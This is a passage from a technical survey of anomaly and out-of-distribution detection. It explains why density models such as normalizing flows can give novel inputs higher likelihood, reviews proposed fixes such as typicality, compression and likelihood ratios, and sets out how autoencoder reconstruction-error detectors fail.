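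The reversal seems to be rare in tabular data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) scored inputs by a normalizing flow's density on 47 tabular data sets. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, higher than the average for any of the 13 other detectors. The researchers counted a result as a reversal only if most other detectors did better than the flow by a clear margin. One data set where the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 therefore didn't count, because most of the other detectors were also below 0.5.

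Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize its average AUROC on these same data sets, so all the averages are probably somewhat too high. The comparison is still good evidence that detection by density works for ordinary tables, most of which have fewer than 100 columns.

### A reversal without modelling error

A high-dimensional example shows that the reversal can occur even if the density model is perfect. Suppose inputs have 3,072 coordinates, like a CIFAR-10 photograph. In normal inputs, each coordinate independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In novel inputs, the mean is also 0 but the variance is 0.5. The detector knows the normal density exactly:

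log p(x) = −(3,072/2) · log 2π − ½‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. This sum averages 3,072 for normal inputs and 1,536 for novel ones. The first term is the same for both, so the log density of novel inputs is higher by an average of

½ × (3,072 − 1,536) = 768 nats,

where a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm. This corresponds to a density about 10^333 times as high.

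The log density of normal inputs has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so the two groups are nearly 20 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is practically 0. With one coordinate instead of 3,072, the AUROC would be about 0.39. Each coordinate adds only a quarter of a nat to the gap on average, but over thousands of coordinates these small differences add up and make an error nearly certain.

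The two groups are nevertheless easy to tell apart. A rule that flagged every input with ‖x‖² below 2,100 would make almost no mistakes.

Normal data almost never include points near the centre, even though their density is so high there. Density is probability *per unit of volume*, and in high dimensions there is very little volume near the centre. Normal inputs lie about 55 units from the origin and novel ones about 39. A ball with the smaller radius has about 10^−462 times the volume of a ball with the larger one. This far outweighs the density advantage of 10^333, so the chance that a normal input falls in the smaller ball is roughly 10^−129.

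Zhang and Wischik use a one-dimensional version of this example to argue that basic probability predicts a higher density for novel inputs, so this is not a paradox. Nalisnick and colleagues explained the house-number result in a similar way, though Zhang and colleagues attribute that result to errors in the fitted models.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Even in low dimensions, which inputs have low density depends on how the data are measured. Suppose a factory makes square plates, 40% with sides spread evenly between 1 and 2 cm and 60% with sides spread evenly between 2 and 3 cm. The density is 0.4 per cm at a side of 1.5 cm and 0.6 per cm at a side of 2.5 cm, so by side length the smaller plate is more anomalous.

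Suppose the factory records areas instead. Near a side length of L, a small change in length changes the area by 2L times as much, so we divide the density by 2L. The density is then 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 per cm² for the smaller plate and 0.6/5 = 0.12 per cm² for the larger one. The larger plate is now more anomalous, although length and area contain the same information.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far such changes can go. They assume that the normal density is positive throughout a convex region and prove three results about continuous, invertible changes of coordinates:

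- *The density can become uniform.* With one measurement, it is enough to replace each value with its percentile. With several, the same procedure works one coordinate at a time, using percentiles among inputs that share the earlier coordinates. The density is then 1 everywhere, so it can't rank anything.
- *The density can take almost any chosen values.* Let s(x) be any continuous function that stays above some positive number. Stretching a single coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point changes the density from p(x) to p(x) ÷ [p(x)/s(x)] = s(x). Someone could choose s to give perfectly ordinary inputs the lowest densities.
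- *Two points can swap densities while the overall distribution stays the same.* This requires at least two dimensions. Converting the data to a standard form, such as a normal distribution, therefore doesn't settle which inputs are anomalous.

One example is an image of 15,625 random pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels all lie in a tiny region of colour space, while the black ones are spread over a region 1,000 times as large, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A detector that uses the exact density therefore flags the dark grey pixels, which a viewer can hardly distinguish from black, and accepts the white ones, which most people would pick out as anomalies.

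Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's decisions should not change under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. The density rule violates this principle. They argue for the principle by analogy with classification. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when a computer stores it in another format, and with unlimited data a classifier could learn the correct label from either format.

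The analogy is imperfect because a classifier has labelled examples, from which it can learn the right answers in any format. A detector trained only on normal data has no examples of failures to show which differences matter, but the choice of coordinates can determine this instead. An engineer who measures washers in millimetres rather than percentiles treats a 1 mm error as larger than a 0.1 mm one, which is legitimate prior knowledge about washers. The guarantee for novel inputs more than τ away from the normal region also depends on coordinates, since stretching the space changes which inputs lie within τ of a training example. Accepting the principle without exceptions would therefore mean giving up fixed distances as well as densities.

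This reply is strongest when someone has chosen the coordinates with possible failures in mind. Pixel values are harder to defend as coordinates because they depend on the camera's sensor and on how the image was processed and shrunk. Le Lan and Dinh allow prior knowledge but want detector builders to state and justify it.

Scoring inputs by the ratio of p to an explicit "background" density makes the score independent of the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The background density is still a guess about how anomalies are distributed, but using p alone amounts to guessing that they are uniform in the chosen coordinates. Switching from side length to area changes that guess, because square plates with uniformly distributed side lengths do not have uniformly distributed areas.

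Zhang and colleagues also object that an input that normal data can never include has zero density in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can make it look more normal than an input that does occur. Le Lan and Dinh respond that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make every density positive. The deep density models used in practice also spread some density over the whole input space, so a change of coordinates can still give such an input a higher density than one that does occur.

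Using probabilities of categories instead of densities still requires a similar choice, because someone has to decide which categories to use. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and all breeds of a species are equally common, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the data and each cat breed 5%. A model that scores animals by breed therefore gives every dog a probability 100 times lower than every cat's. Scoring by species gives dogs and cats the same probability, which makes more sense if the goal is to detect other animals.

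### When a worse density model detects better

Training a model to give high density to normal data doesn't necessarily make it better at detection, as Zhang and colleagues show with a short argument. Suppose normal data have density p and novel inputs have density q, which is positive everywhere. Consider a model whose density is proportional to p(x)/q(x), assuming that this has a finite total. It is the wrong model of the normal data unless q is uniform. But its low-density inputs are exactly those with a high q(x)/p(x), so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no detector for q can do better, including one that uses the true density p.

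Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Normal inputs have mean 0, novel inputs have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The correct value, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of about 0.855. Moving μ to −2 worsens the model's fit to the normal data by an average of 2 nats but raises the AUROC to about 0.921. This is nearly the best possible score, which the AUROC approaches as μ goes to minus infinity.

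The correct model gives −3 and 3 the same anomaly score, although novel inputs are far more likely to be near 3. Moving μ to the left gives inputs on the right higher scores, which helps only if the novel inputs are on that side. If their mean were −2, the correct model would still have an AUROC of 0.855, while the shifted model's would fall to about 0.145. A wrong model can detect a particular kind of failure better than the true density, but normal data alone aren't enough to determine which wrong model to choose.

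Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on images. The true density of real photographs is unknown, so they used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the "true" distribution and generated 40,000 images from it. They then trained a second Glow on these images for only 50 epochs (passes through the data). The second model fit new images from the first worse than the true density did, averaging 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45. Yet it was better at distinguishing such images from celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true density. Its errors had lowered the density of both kinds of image, but had lowered it more for the faces.

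The same conflict appears with features from a trained classifier. Li and colleagues took feature vectors for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class. They started with the covariance matrix estimated from the data, which describes how the features vary together, and gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which treats the features as independent and equally variable. As they did so, the fit to images from the 1,000 classes steadily worsened, while detection of images from other classes steadily improved.

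A better fit sometimes helps detection, however. Li and colleagues also trained normalizing flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors. Detection improved with the fit at first, then got worse as the fit improved further.

Their final test used the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The anomaly score was the diffusion loss, which measures how badly the model removes noise from an image. This score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on a collection of texture photographs. The model could often restore noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on that collection. Because the diffusion loss only approximates a bound on the density, the failure does not prove that the model's exact density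 would do equally badly.

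## Why new inputs can score as likely, and the proposed repairs

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a density model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles can assign a higher density to pictures of house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles. Most of these explanations suggest a change to the anomaly score, and each change relies on an assumption about what novel inputs look like.

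### Typical sets

In high dimensions, a distribution may almost never produce the points where its density is highest, as in the earlier example with 3,072 independent coordinates. Information theorists describe where the probability lies with the *typical set*. The *entropy* H of a distribution p is the average of −log p(x) over inputs drawn from p. A sequence of N independent inputs is typical if

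H − ε ≤ −(1/N) · [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)] ≤ H + ε

for some small ε. When N is large, almost every sequence drawn from p is typical. A single photograph can behave like a long sequence because it has thousands of pixel values.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed flagging inputs that fall outside the fitted model's typical set. Their anomaly score is |−log p_θ(x) − Ĥ|, where Ĥ is the average of −log p_θ over the training data. An unusually high density therefore raises the score as much as an unusually low one.

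In the example, normal coordinates have variance 1 and novel ones have variance 0.5. The score is ½ · |‖x‖² − 3,072|. About 95% of normal inputs score below 77, while novel inputs average 768, so the typicality test catches practically all of the novel inputs.

But the vector (√3,072, 0, 0, …, 0) has a squared length of exactly 3,072, so its score is 0, the lowest possible. Its first coordinate is about 55 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance that a normal input has any coordinate that large is below 10^−665. The test passes this vector because the density depends only on length, not on how that length is distributed among the coordinates.

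Nalisnick and colleagues mostly tested batches of images from one source, averaging −log p_θ over each batch. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew batches from held-out normal images and found the score that 99% of those batches stayed below. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Testing in batches doesn't help much on a production line where each nut has to be judged individually.

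The test did badly when novel images had ordinary densities. On CIFAR-100, which is near OOD for CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, CIFAR images had an average density closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could catch the CIFAR images without also flagging the faces.

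### Image complexity and compression

A simple identity shows how the variety within a set of novel inputs affects their scores. If the novel inputs have distribution Q and the model has distribution P_θ, then, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out,

average of −log p_θ(x) over Q = KL(Q‖P_θ) + H(Q).

KL(Q‖P_θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if Q and P_θ are the same and grows as they differ more. It raises the scores of novel inputs, which is what a detector should do. H(Q) is the entropy of the novel inputs, and it does not depend on how different they are from normal ones.

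In the Gaussian example, the divergence raises the average score of novel inputs by about 297 nats, but their entropy is about 1,065 nats lower than that of normal inputs, which produces the 768-nat reversal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that house-number images also have lower entropy than CIFAR-10 photographs because they are simpler.

Serrà and colleagues noticed that the densities of images were strongly correlated with how well the images compress, and proposed correcting for this. *The Signal in the Noise* gives the corrected score as

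−log₂ p_θ(x) / d − c(x),

where d is the number of pixel values and c(x) is the number of bits per pixel value in the image's PNG file. Suppose a photograph of a frog scores 3.5 bits by density and takes 5.5 bits in PNG, while a house number scores 2.4 and takes 3.4. The density score ranks the frog as more anomalous. The corrected scores are −2.0 for the frog and −1.0 for the house number, which is the right order.

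The correction uses PNG as a model of novel inputs. The score multiplied by d is the logarithm of 2^(−b(x))/p_θ(x), where b(x) is the size of the PNG file in bits. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is the best score if p_θ is correct and each extra bit in the file makes a novel image half as probable. The correction therefore assumes that novel images tend to be simple, which is more accurate for house numbers than for scratches on a smooth metal surface.

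Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that the correction raised a flow's AUROC for detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 images from 0.063 to 0.835. For detecting CIFAR-10 images among house numbers, it lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771. They note that researchers often leave out easy pairs like the second, which hides this drop in performance.

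*The Signal in the Noise* reports worse failures with faces. When celebrity faces were the normal data, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 on CIFAR-10 images and from 0.179 to 0.077 on house numbers. The second result is surprising because the correction should help with images like house numbers.

### Shared backgrounds and likelihood ratios

The 2019 paper that introduced likelihood ratios for deep generative models blamed background statistics that normal and novel inputs share. Suppose an image's density is the product of one factor for its background and another for its content. A common type of background can then outweigh unfamiliar content. If a second model r has the same background factor, the anomaly score

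log r(x) − log p_θ(x)

cancels it and leaves only the comparison of content. The 2019 paper trained r on randomly perturbed normal inputs, which should destroy much of the content while keeping the general statistics of the background. Other researchers have trained it on millions of unrelated images.

The ratio also removes the entropy term because, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain, H(Q) appears in both average log densities and cancels. Averaged over Q, the score is KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(Q‖R), where R is the background distribution. The repair requires the background model to fit novel inputs reasonably well compared with normal ones.

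The Gaussian example shows what happens when it doesn't. Suppose an engineer creates background data by adding noise of variance 1 to every normal coordinate, so that the background has variance 2. The score is then ‖x‖²/4 plus a constant. It is still lower for the novel inputs, by an average of 384 nats instead of 768, because the noise made the background more varied than the normal data, while the novel inputs are less varied.

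Results on images depend heavily on the flow and the background model. Kamkari and colleagues found that using a ratio raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 images only from 0.063 to 0.299, and lowered it from 0.987 to 0.302 for CIFAR-10 images among house numbers. Kim and Yoon (2026, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*) used a different flow and obtained 0.851 and 0.964 on the same two tests. But their ratio scored only 0.183 for CIFAR-10 images among celebrity faces, compared with 0.582 for plain density.

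### Local pixel patterns

Kirichenko and colleagues attributed the problem to the architecture of normalizing flows. Flows for images rely on correlations between neighbouring pixels and on fine local detail, which are similar in most photographs. A flow that has learned to predict a pixel from its neighbours therefore predicts pixels even more accurately in a smooth picture of a house number than in a picture of a frog. The Gaussian example applies here if each coordinate is the error in predicting one pixel. The house number is the new image, but its errors are smaller, so it gets a higher density.

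One repair makes local prediction harder. Many flows use *coupling layers*, which leave some pixel values unchanged and use them to rescale and shift the others. Kirichenko and colleagues changed which pixels a layer leaves unchanged. Other researchers replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small patches of an image, with layers that connect all the pixels. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved detection on the problem pairs, even though the flow fitted normal images less well.

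A more drastic repair is to model a classifier's feature vectors instead of pixels. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on these vectors and computed densities from it by numerical integration. They tested the method on OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates near from far OOD data. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets include house numbers and textures. The table compares the density score's AUROC with the highest AUROC among six other detectors using the same classifier.

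| Normal data | Density, near OOD | Best other, near OOD | Density, far OOD | Best other, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.794 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 | 0.837 | 0.638 | 0.939 |

The reversal on house numbers disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.933 when CIFAR-10 was the normal data. But on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, near OOD detection was barely better than guessing, at 0.522. Järve and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may have been too small for that many classes. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features did much better, scoring 0.709, though it scored only 0.692 on CIFAR-10.

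This method relies on the classifier's features to retain whatever makes a novel input different. Density scores are usually justified by assuming that novel inputs are uniformly distributed, and this method makes the same assumption in feature space. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation of the space always makes the distribution uniform, but finding that transformation would require knowing where the novel inputs are.

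### Low intrinsic dimension

Real images occupy a small part of pixel space. Kamkari and colleagues base their explanation on the *local intrinsic dimension* of that part, which is the number of independent directions in which an input at a given point can vary while staying among the data. This dimension is 2 on a sheet and 1 on a thread, even if both lie in three-dimensional space.

Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability near a sheet and 1% near a distant thread. Both are 0.001 thick and extend about one unit in their other directions. The thread has so little volume that the density at its centre is about ten times that at the sheet's centre, although only one sample in 100 falls near the thread. With thousands of dimensions instead of three, the thread can have the higher density even if its share of the probability is vanishingly small. If house numbers lie on such a thread, the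 model can give them a high density and never generate one.

This also explains why the reversal usually goes one way. If novel inputs varied in more directions than normal ones, a high density over that large volume would add up to a high probability. The model would then often generate such inputs, which it doesn't.

The repair uses one threshold for density and another for intrinsic dimension. The detector flags an input if its density is low, or if its density is high but its intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the noise vector change the image. They count the directions in which the image changes by more than a cutoff, which they set using training data.

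With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the method raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 on house numbers and from 0.391 to 0.655 on faces. Unlike the compression correction, it didn't reduce the AUROC on the easy pairs of data sets. However, these AUROCs use the pair of thresholds that catches the most novel inputs at each false alarm rate. An engineer without examples of novel inputs couldn't choose thresholds this way, so the AUROCs are probably too high. Most pairs of data sets in the main comparison are also very different from each other. The most similar pair is handwritten digits and handwritten characters from other alphabets, where the AUROC rose from 0.796 to 0.855.

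The two-threshold test misses novel inputs that have a high density and an estimated dimension as high as that of normal inputs. In the Gaussian example, the model varies equally in all 3,072 directions at every point, so the estimated dimension is the same for every input. The test would therefore accept the low-variance inputs that the typicality test catches.

### Whether the fitted model is to blame

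Zhang and colleagues assume that the distributions of house-number and CIFAR-10 images have supports that don't overlap, and they attribute the reversal to errors in the fitted model.

The errors could be very small. Suppose there are a million normal inputs, all equally probable, and 10,000 novel ones with zero probability. A model that moves 1% of the total probability to the novel inputs gives each of them a probability of 10^−6, while each normal input gets 0.99 × 10^−6. The novel inputs now score as more likely than the normal ones, but the average −log p_θ of normal inputs has risen only from 13.8155 to 13.8255. With 100 novel inputs, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to reverse the scores, and the average rises only to 13.8156. A model can therefore fit held-out data almost perfectly, generate good images and still produce a reversal.

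The gap for house numbers is far larger, but it is a factor of only about 2.1 per pixel value. If house numbers occupied a region slightly less than half as wide in each dimension, the region's volume would be so much smaller that a tiny share of the probability could produce the observed densities.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Among sequences of 100 independent digits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, the most probable is 100 ones. It isn't typical, because typical sequences have about 75 ones. Replacing one 75-ones sequence in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. A detector using the new set would accept the all-ones sequence and flag the ordinary-looking one it replaced, but nothing about size or probability favours the typical set over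 the new one.

Defenders of typicality can answer that the choice of test depends on which novel inputs are likely. A broken machine might easily produce 100 ones in a row, but hardly any plausible fault would produce one particular irregular sequence and no others. This answer justifies the typicality test by making an assumption about failures, and Zhang and colleagues themselves hold that detection needs such an assumption.

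They also object that no detector could perfectly separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images if the two overlapped. This is true, but the unavoidable error could be negligible, as it is in the Gaussian example.

Kamkari and colleagues offer evidence against poor fit as the cause. They compared the densities a model gives to novel images and to images it generated. By definition, a model perfectly describes the distribution of its own samples, but a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than its own samples. So a perfect density model can produce a reversal with realistic images. This doesn't show that the true distribution of clothing pictures gives digits a high density, since the model's distribution may contain the errors that Zhang and colleagues describe.

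Training experiments don't settle the question either. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow can learn to give particular novel images a low density if training penalizes their density directly. Zhang and colleagues did the same with an autoregressive model, which still fit normal images well. But both sides agree that images of house numbers have almost no total probability under the model, so lowering their density should barely affect the model's fit to normal images, whichever side is right.

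Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem emphasize entropy, but they take the finite scores observed for novel inputs as a sign that estimation error may also contribute. If the supports didn't overlap and the model were perfect, KL(Q‖P_θ) would be infinite, and so would those scores.

The typicality test can be useful under either explanation. Nalisnick and colleagues defined it by the model's typical set rather than the true distribution's, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it can correct for densities that are wrongly high. The dispute matters more for deciding what to improve. If estimation error is the cause, a model with the right density outside the normal data would need no special score, but fitting the normal data more closely is not enough to produce such a model.

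### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon try to correct the entropy difference directly by adding random noise to inputs, which raises their entropy. In the Gaussian example, adding noise with a variance above 0.5 to only the novel inputs would make them more varied than normal ones and put the density scores in the right order. When they added noise only to images of house numbers, the AUROC of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 rose almost to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01.

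In real use, novel inputs aren't labeled as novel, so the method adds more noise to inputs that look less familiar. A network trained on ImageNet computes features for each test image, and the detector finds the highest cosine similarity λ between these features and those of any training image. It then adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) and scores the noisy image by its density under the flow. A similarity of 0.95 gives a standard deviation of 0.02, and a similarity of 0.7 gives 0.12.

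On ten pairs of data sets, the AUROC was never below 0.92. For detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 0.026 to 0.992. But using 1 − λ alone as the anomaly score did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs. Replacing the image with pure noise of a similarly chosen strength worked about as well as adding noise to it. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy affects a flow's densities more than content does. The simpler explanation for the detection results is that they came almost entirely from the pretrained features.

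They also tested whether the flow adds anything when similarity is a weak signal. They drew similarities at random to give an AUROC of about 0.76 on their own, and combining them with the flow raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, house numbers were the normal data in this test, and the combined method did much worse than the flow's density without added noise, which had scored above 0.99 on all three pairs. None of the ten pairs is a standard near OOD test such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

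### Testing a flow's noise vector

A perfect flow turns normal images into noise vectors whose elements are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 3,072 elements, a single image provides enough data to test this. *The Signal in the Noise* uses two tests and doesn't compute the image's density at all:

- *The Anderson–Darling statistic* compares the sorted elements with what a standard normal distribution would produce. It rises if their mean, spread or shape is wrong.
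- *The variation of the power spectrum* looks for repeating patterns. The spectrum measures how strongly each frequency is present. For pure noise, its standard deviation divided by its mean is about 1, and regular patterns raise this ratio.

The detector converts each statistic into a percentile among held-out normal images and uses the higher percentile as the anomaly score. A threshold set on held-out normal data can control the false alarm rate even if the flow is a poor model, but the detector will then miss more novel inputs.

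The Anderson–Darling test would catch the vector with all its length in one coordinate, since 3,071 zeros and a 55 look nothing like normal draws. But other unusual vectors would pass. Suppose that in every novel input, each successive group of three coordinates has a positive product. A vector of independent standard normal draws has this property with probability below 10^−308. Yet each coordinate of the novel inputs can follow a standard normal distribution, with any two independent, so the tests would flag these inputs hardly more often than independent normal draws.

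The table gives AUROCs for the same flow architecture, trained separately on each set of normal data.

| Normal data | Novel data | Density | Typicality | Noise-vector tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
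| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The faces in these tests were originally larger than CIFAR-10 images, and how researchers match the sizes can determine the result. An earlier diffusion-based detector scored 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against faces when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which blurred them, but 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead. *The Signal in the Noise* uses shrunken images, so its score of 0.671 is more believable than many higher ones.

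The tests also averaged 0.85 on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, compared with 0.69 for typicality. Their lowest score was 0.60, for changes in contrast. They wrongly flagged some normal images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow left visible patches in the noise vector. The evaluation covers corrupted images and data sets very different from the training data, but not near-OOD classes, which are new classes similar to the training classes.

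### Uncertainty in a diffusion model

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how uncertain a diffusion model is when it removes noise. The detector adds noise of standard deviation σ to an image and estimates how much the possible original images vary, given the noisy one. The *posterior covariance* describes this variation and equals σ² times the Jacobian of the ideal denoiser. The detector estimates the covariance's largest eigenvalues, which are the variances in the most uncertain directions, by slightly changing the noisy image and measuring how much the denoised result changes. It adds these eigenvalues, standardizes the sum using training images, and repeats this at several noise levels.

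The theoretical argument is that novel inputs lead to larger denoising errors and therefore more uncertainty. But the underlying proposition is that when two denoisers are run on the same data, the one trained on a different distribution does worse. This doesn't show that a single denoiser does worse on novel inputs than on normal ones.

In the Gaussian example, the denoiser does better on novel inputs than on normal ones. With σ = 1, the best estimate of the original is half the noisy input, and the average squared error per coordinate is 0.5 for normal inputs and 0.375 for novel ones. The posterior covariance is the same for every input, so EigenScore would do no better than guessing. The covariance varies between real photographs, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is larger for novel ones.

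Shoushtari and colleagues report clear separation on near OOD data, between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though the diffusion model's likelihoods for the two datasets overlap heavily. Across their benchmarks, they report an AUROC up to 5% higher than that of the best competing method.

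## Detection by reconstruction error

A detector can work without a probability model by compressing each input, rebuilding it from the compressed version and measuring how much the copy differs from the original. Engineers use such detectors in industrial inspection, medical imaging, network monitoring and video surveillance.

### How an autoencoder scores an input

The usual network for this is an *autoencoder*, which processes an input x of n numbers as follows:

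1. The *encoder* g turns x into a shorter list of d numbers, z = g(x), known as the latent code.
2. Only these d numbers pass to the rest of the network. This narrow point is the *bottleneck*.
3. The *decoder* h expands the code into a reconstruction x̂ = h(z), which has n numbers again.
4. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between x and x̂.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the average reconstruction error on normal inputs. Since the code is too short to hold every detail, the network has to rely on regularities in the normal data, such as the shape of a nut. The method assumes that inputs without these regularities will be reconstructed poorly. For example, the reconstruction of a scratched nut should lack the scratch, so comparing it with the original picture would reveal the defect.

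Training does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs have high reconstruction error. It lowers the error on normal inputs but does not constrain it on others. A density model is more constrained because its total probability must be 1, so raising the density in one place lowers it in others. Reconstruction error has no such limit, and a network whose bottleneck is as wide as its input (d = n) could copy every input with zero error.

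### Two failures of linear autoencoders

An autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck can't copy every input, but it can still reconstruct some very unusual inputs accurately enough that the detector misses them. Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors that normally agree, and each input (x, y) gives their readings in degrees above the usual temperature. The training data are points near the origin on the line y = x. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can reconstruct them perfectly by encoding each point as z = (x + y)/2 and decoding z as (z, z).

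If the machine overheats by 100 degrees, the input is (100, 100). Its code is 100 and its reconstruction is (100, 100), so the error is zero. If the sensors instead read (1, −1), the code is 0, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. The detector therefore flags a two-degree disagreement between the sensors but misses the overheating.

A linear autoencoder can also reconstruct an abnormal input perfectly if that input is a sum of normal ones. Suppose a machine has two motors that should never run together, so normal inputs have the form (x, 0) or (0, y). A linear autoencoder that reconstructs these inputs exactly sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to themselves, so it must also send their sum, (1, 1), to itself. The error is again zero, even though (1, 1) means both motors are running, which never happens in normal data.

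Narrowing the code to one number doesn't solve this. If the autoencoder keeps x and discards y, the normal input (0, 1) has a squared error of 1, while the abnormal input (2, 0.5) has an error of 0.25. A nonlinear rule can do better by keeping the larger coordinate and setting the other to zero. This reconstructs every normal input perfectly and gives the abnormal input (1, 1) a squared error of 1.

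The overheating example extends to any number of dimensions, as Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, show by building on work from the 1980s. Principal component analysis finds the d directions along which normal data vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix V, the reconstruction of a centred input x is xVVᵀ. Now take any input of the form a = cVᵀ, where c is a list of d numbers. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

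aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the error is zero however large c is. Starting at the edge of the projected training data and moving outward gives inputs arbitrarily far from every training example, all with zero error. A fully trained linear autoencoder finds the same d-dimensional subspace, so it has the same blind spot.

### Nonlinear autoencoders

Most practical autoencoders use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. This makes the network nonlinear among the training data, but Bouman and Heskes argue that past the edge of the data no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and can extrapolate like one. If the encoder and decoder don't match exactly there, the reconstruction error eventually grows.

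The tests used two-dimensional data sets with 100 points per cluster, and the autoencoders compressed each point to one number. When trained on a single cluster, a ReLU autoencoder reconstructed points in a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower error than in much of the region the normal data occupied. Such regions were larger when the data lay along a curve. With two clusters, inputs in the gap between them also had low errors.

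Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very large or very small inputs, extrapolated less. A sigmoid autoencoder modelled the single cluster well, but with two clusters it also had a band of low error between them. Many points in that band had lower errors than some normal points, but none had a lower error than every normal point. Deep networks with sigmoid units are also harder to train.

In the image experiment, the normal data were handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. The autoencoder had a two-number code, so Bouman and Heskes could search the codes on a grid. They decoded each code into an artificial image, passed the image through the autoencoder and measured its reconstruction error. One artificial image had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The artificial image shared some features with the normal digits but didn't look like any of them. When the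 normal data were 0s and 1s, they found a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on a real digit was 1.61.

The failures occurred even with a two-number code, which is far too small to copy digits. This bears on a dispute about what causes such failures. Some researchers blame autoencoders that learn to copy their input, and others have shown that a small enough code prevents copying.

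The search looked for the worst inputs, so it doesn't indicate how often real failures would fall in these regions. Whether the regions appeared also depended on which digits were normal and on the random numbers used to start training, and some vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next. One region contained 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a detector should accept, so low error on an unfamiliar image isn't always a mistake. Still, normal data alone isn't enough to tell whether a trained autoencoder will miss future failures. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least running a similar search before relying on an autoencoder.

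### Reconstructing too much or too little

The two-motor example contains two opposite errors, which Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, study in a preprint. They describe normal data as several groups, each with its own directions of variation, and distinguish three sets:

- The *union* contains the inputs that belong to at least one group. In the example, this is the two axes.
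- The *join* is the smallest linear space that contains every group, which here is the whole plane.
- The *meet* contains only what all the groups share, which here is the origin.

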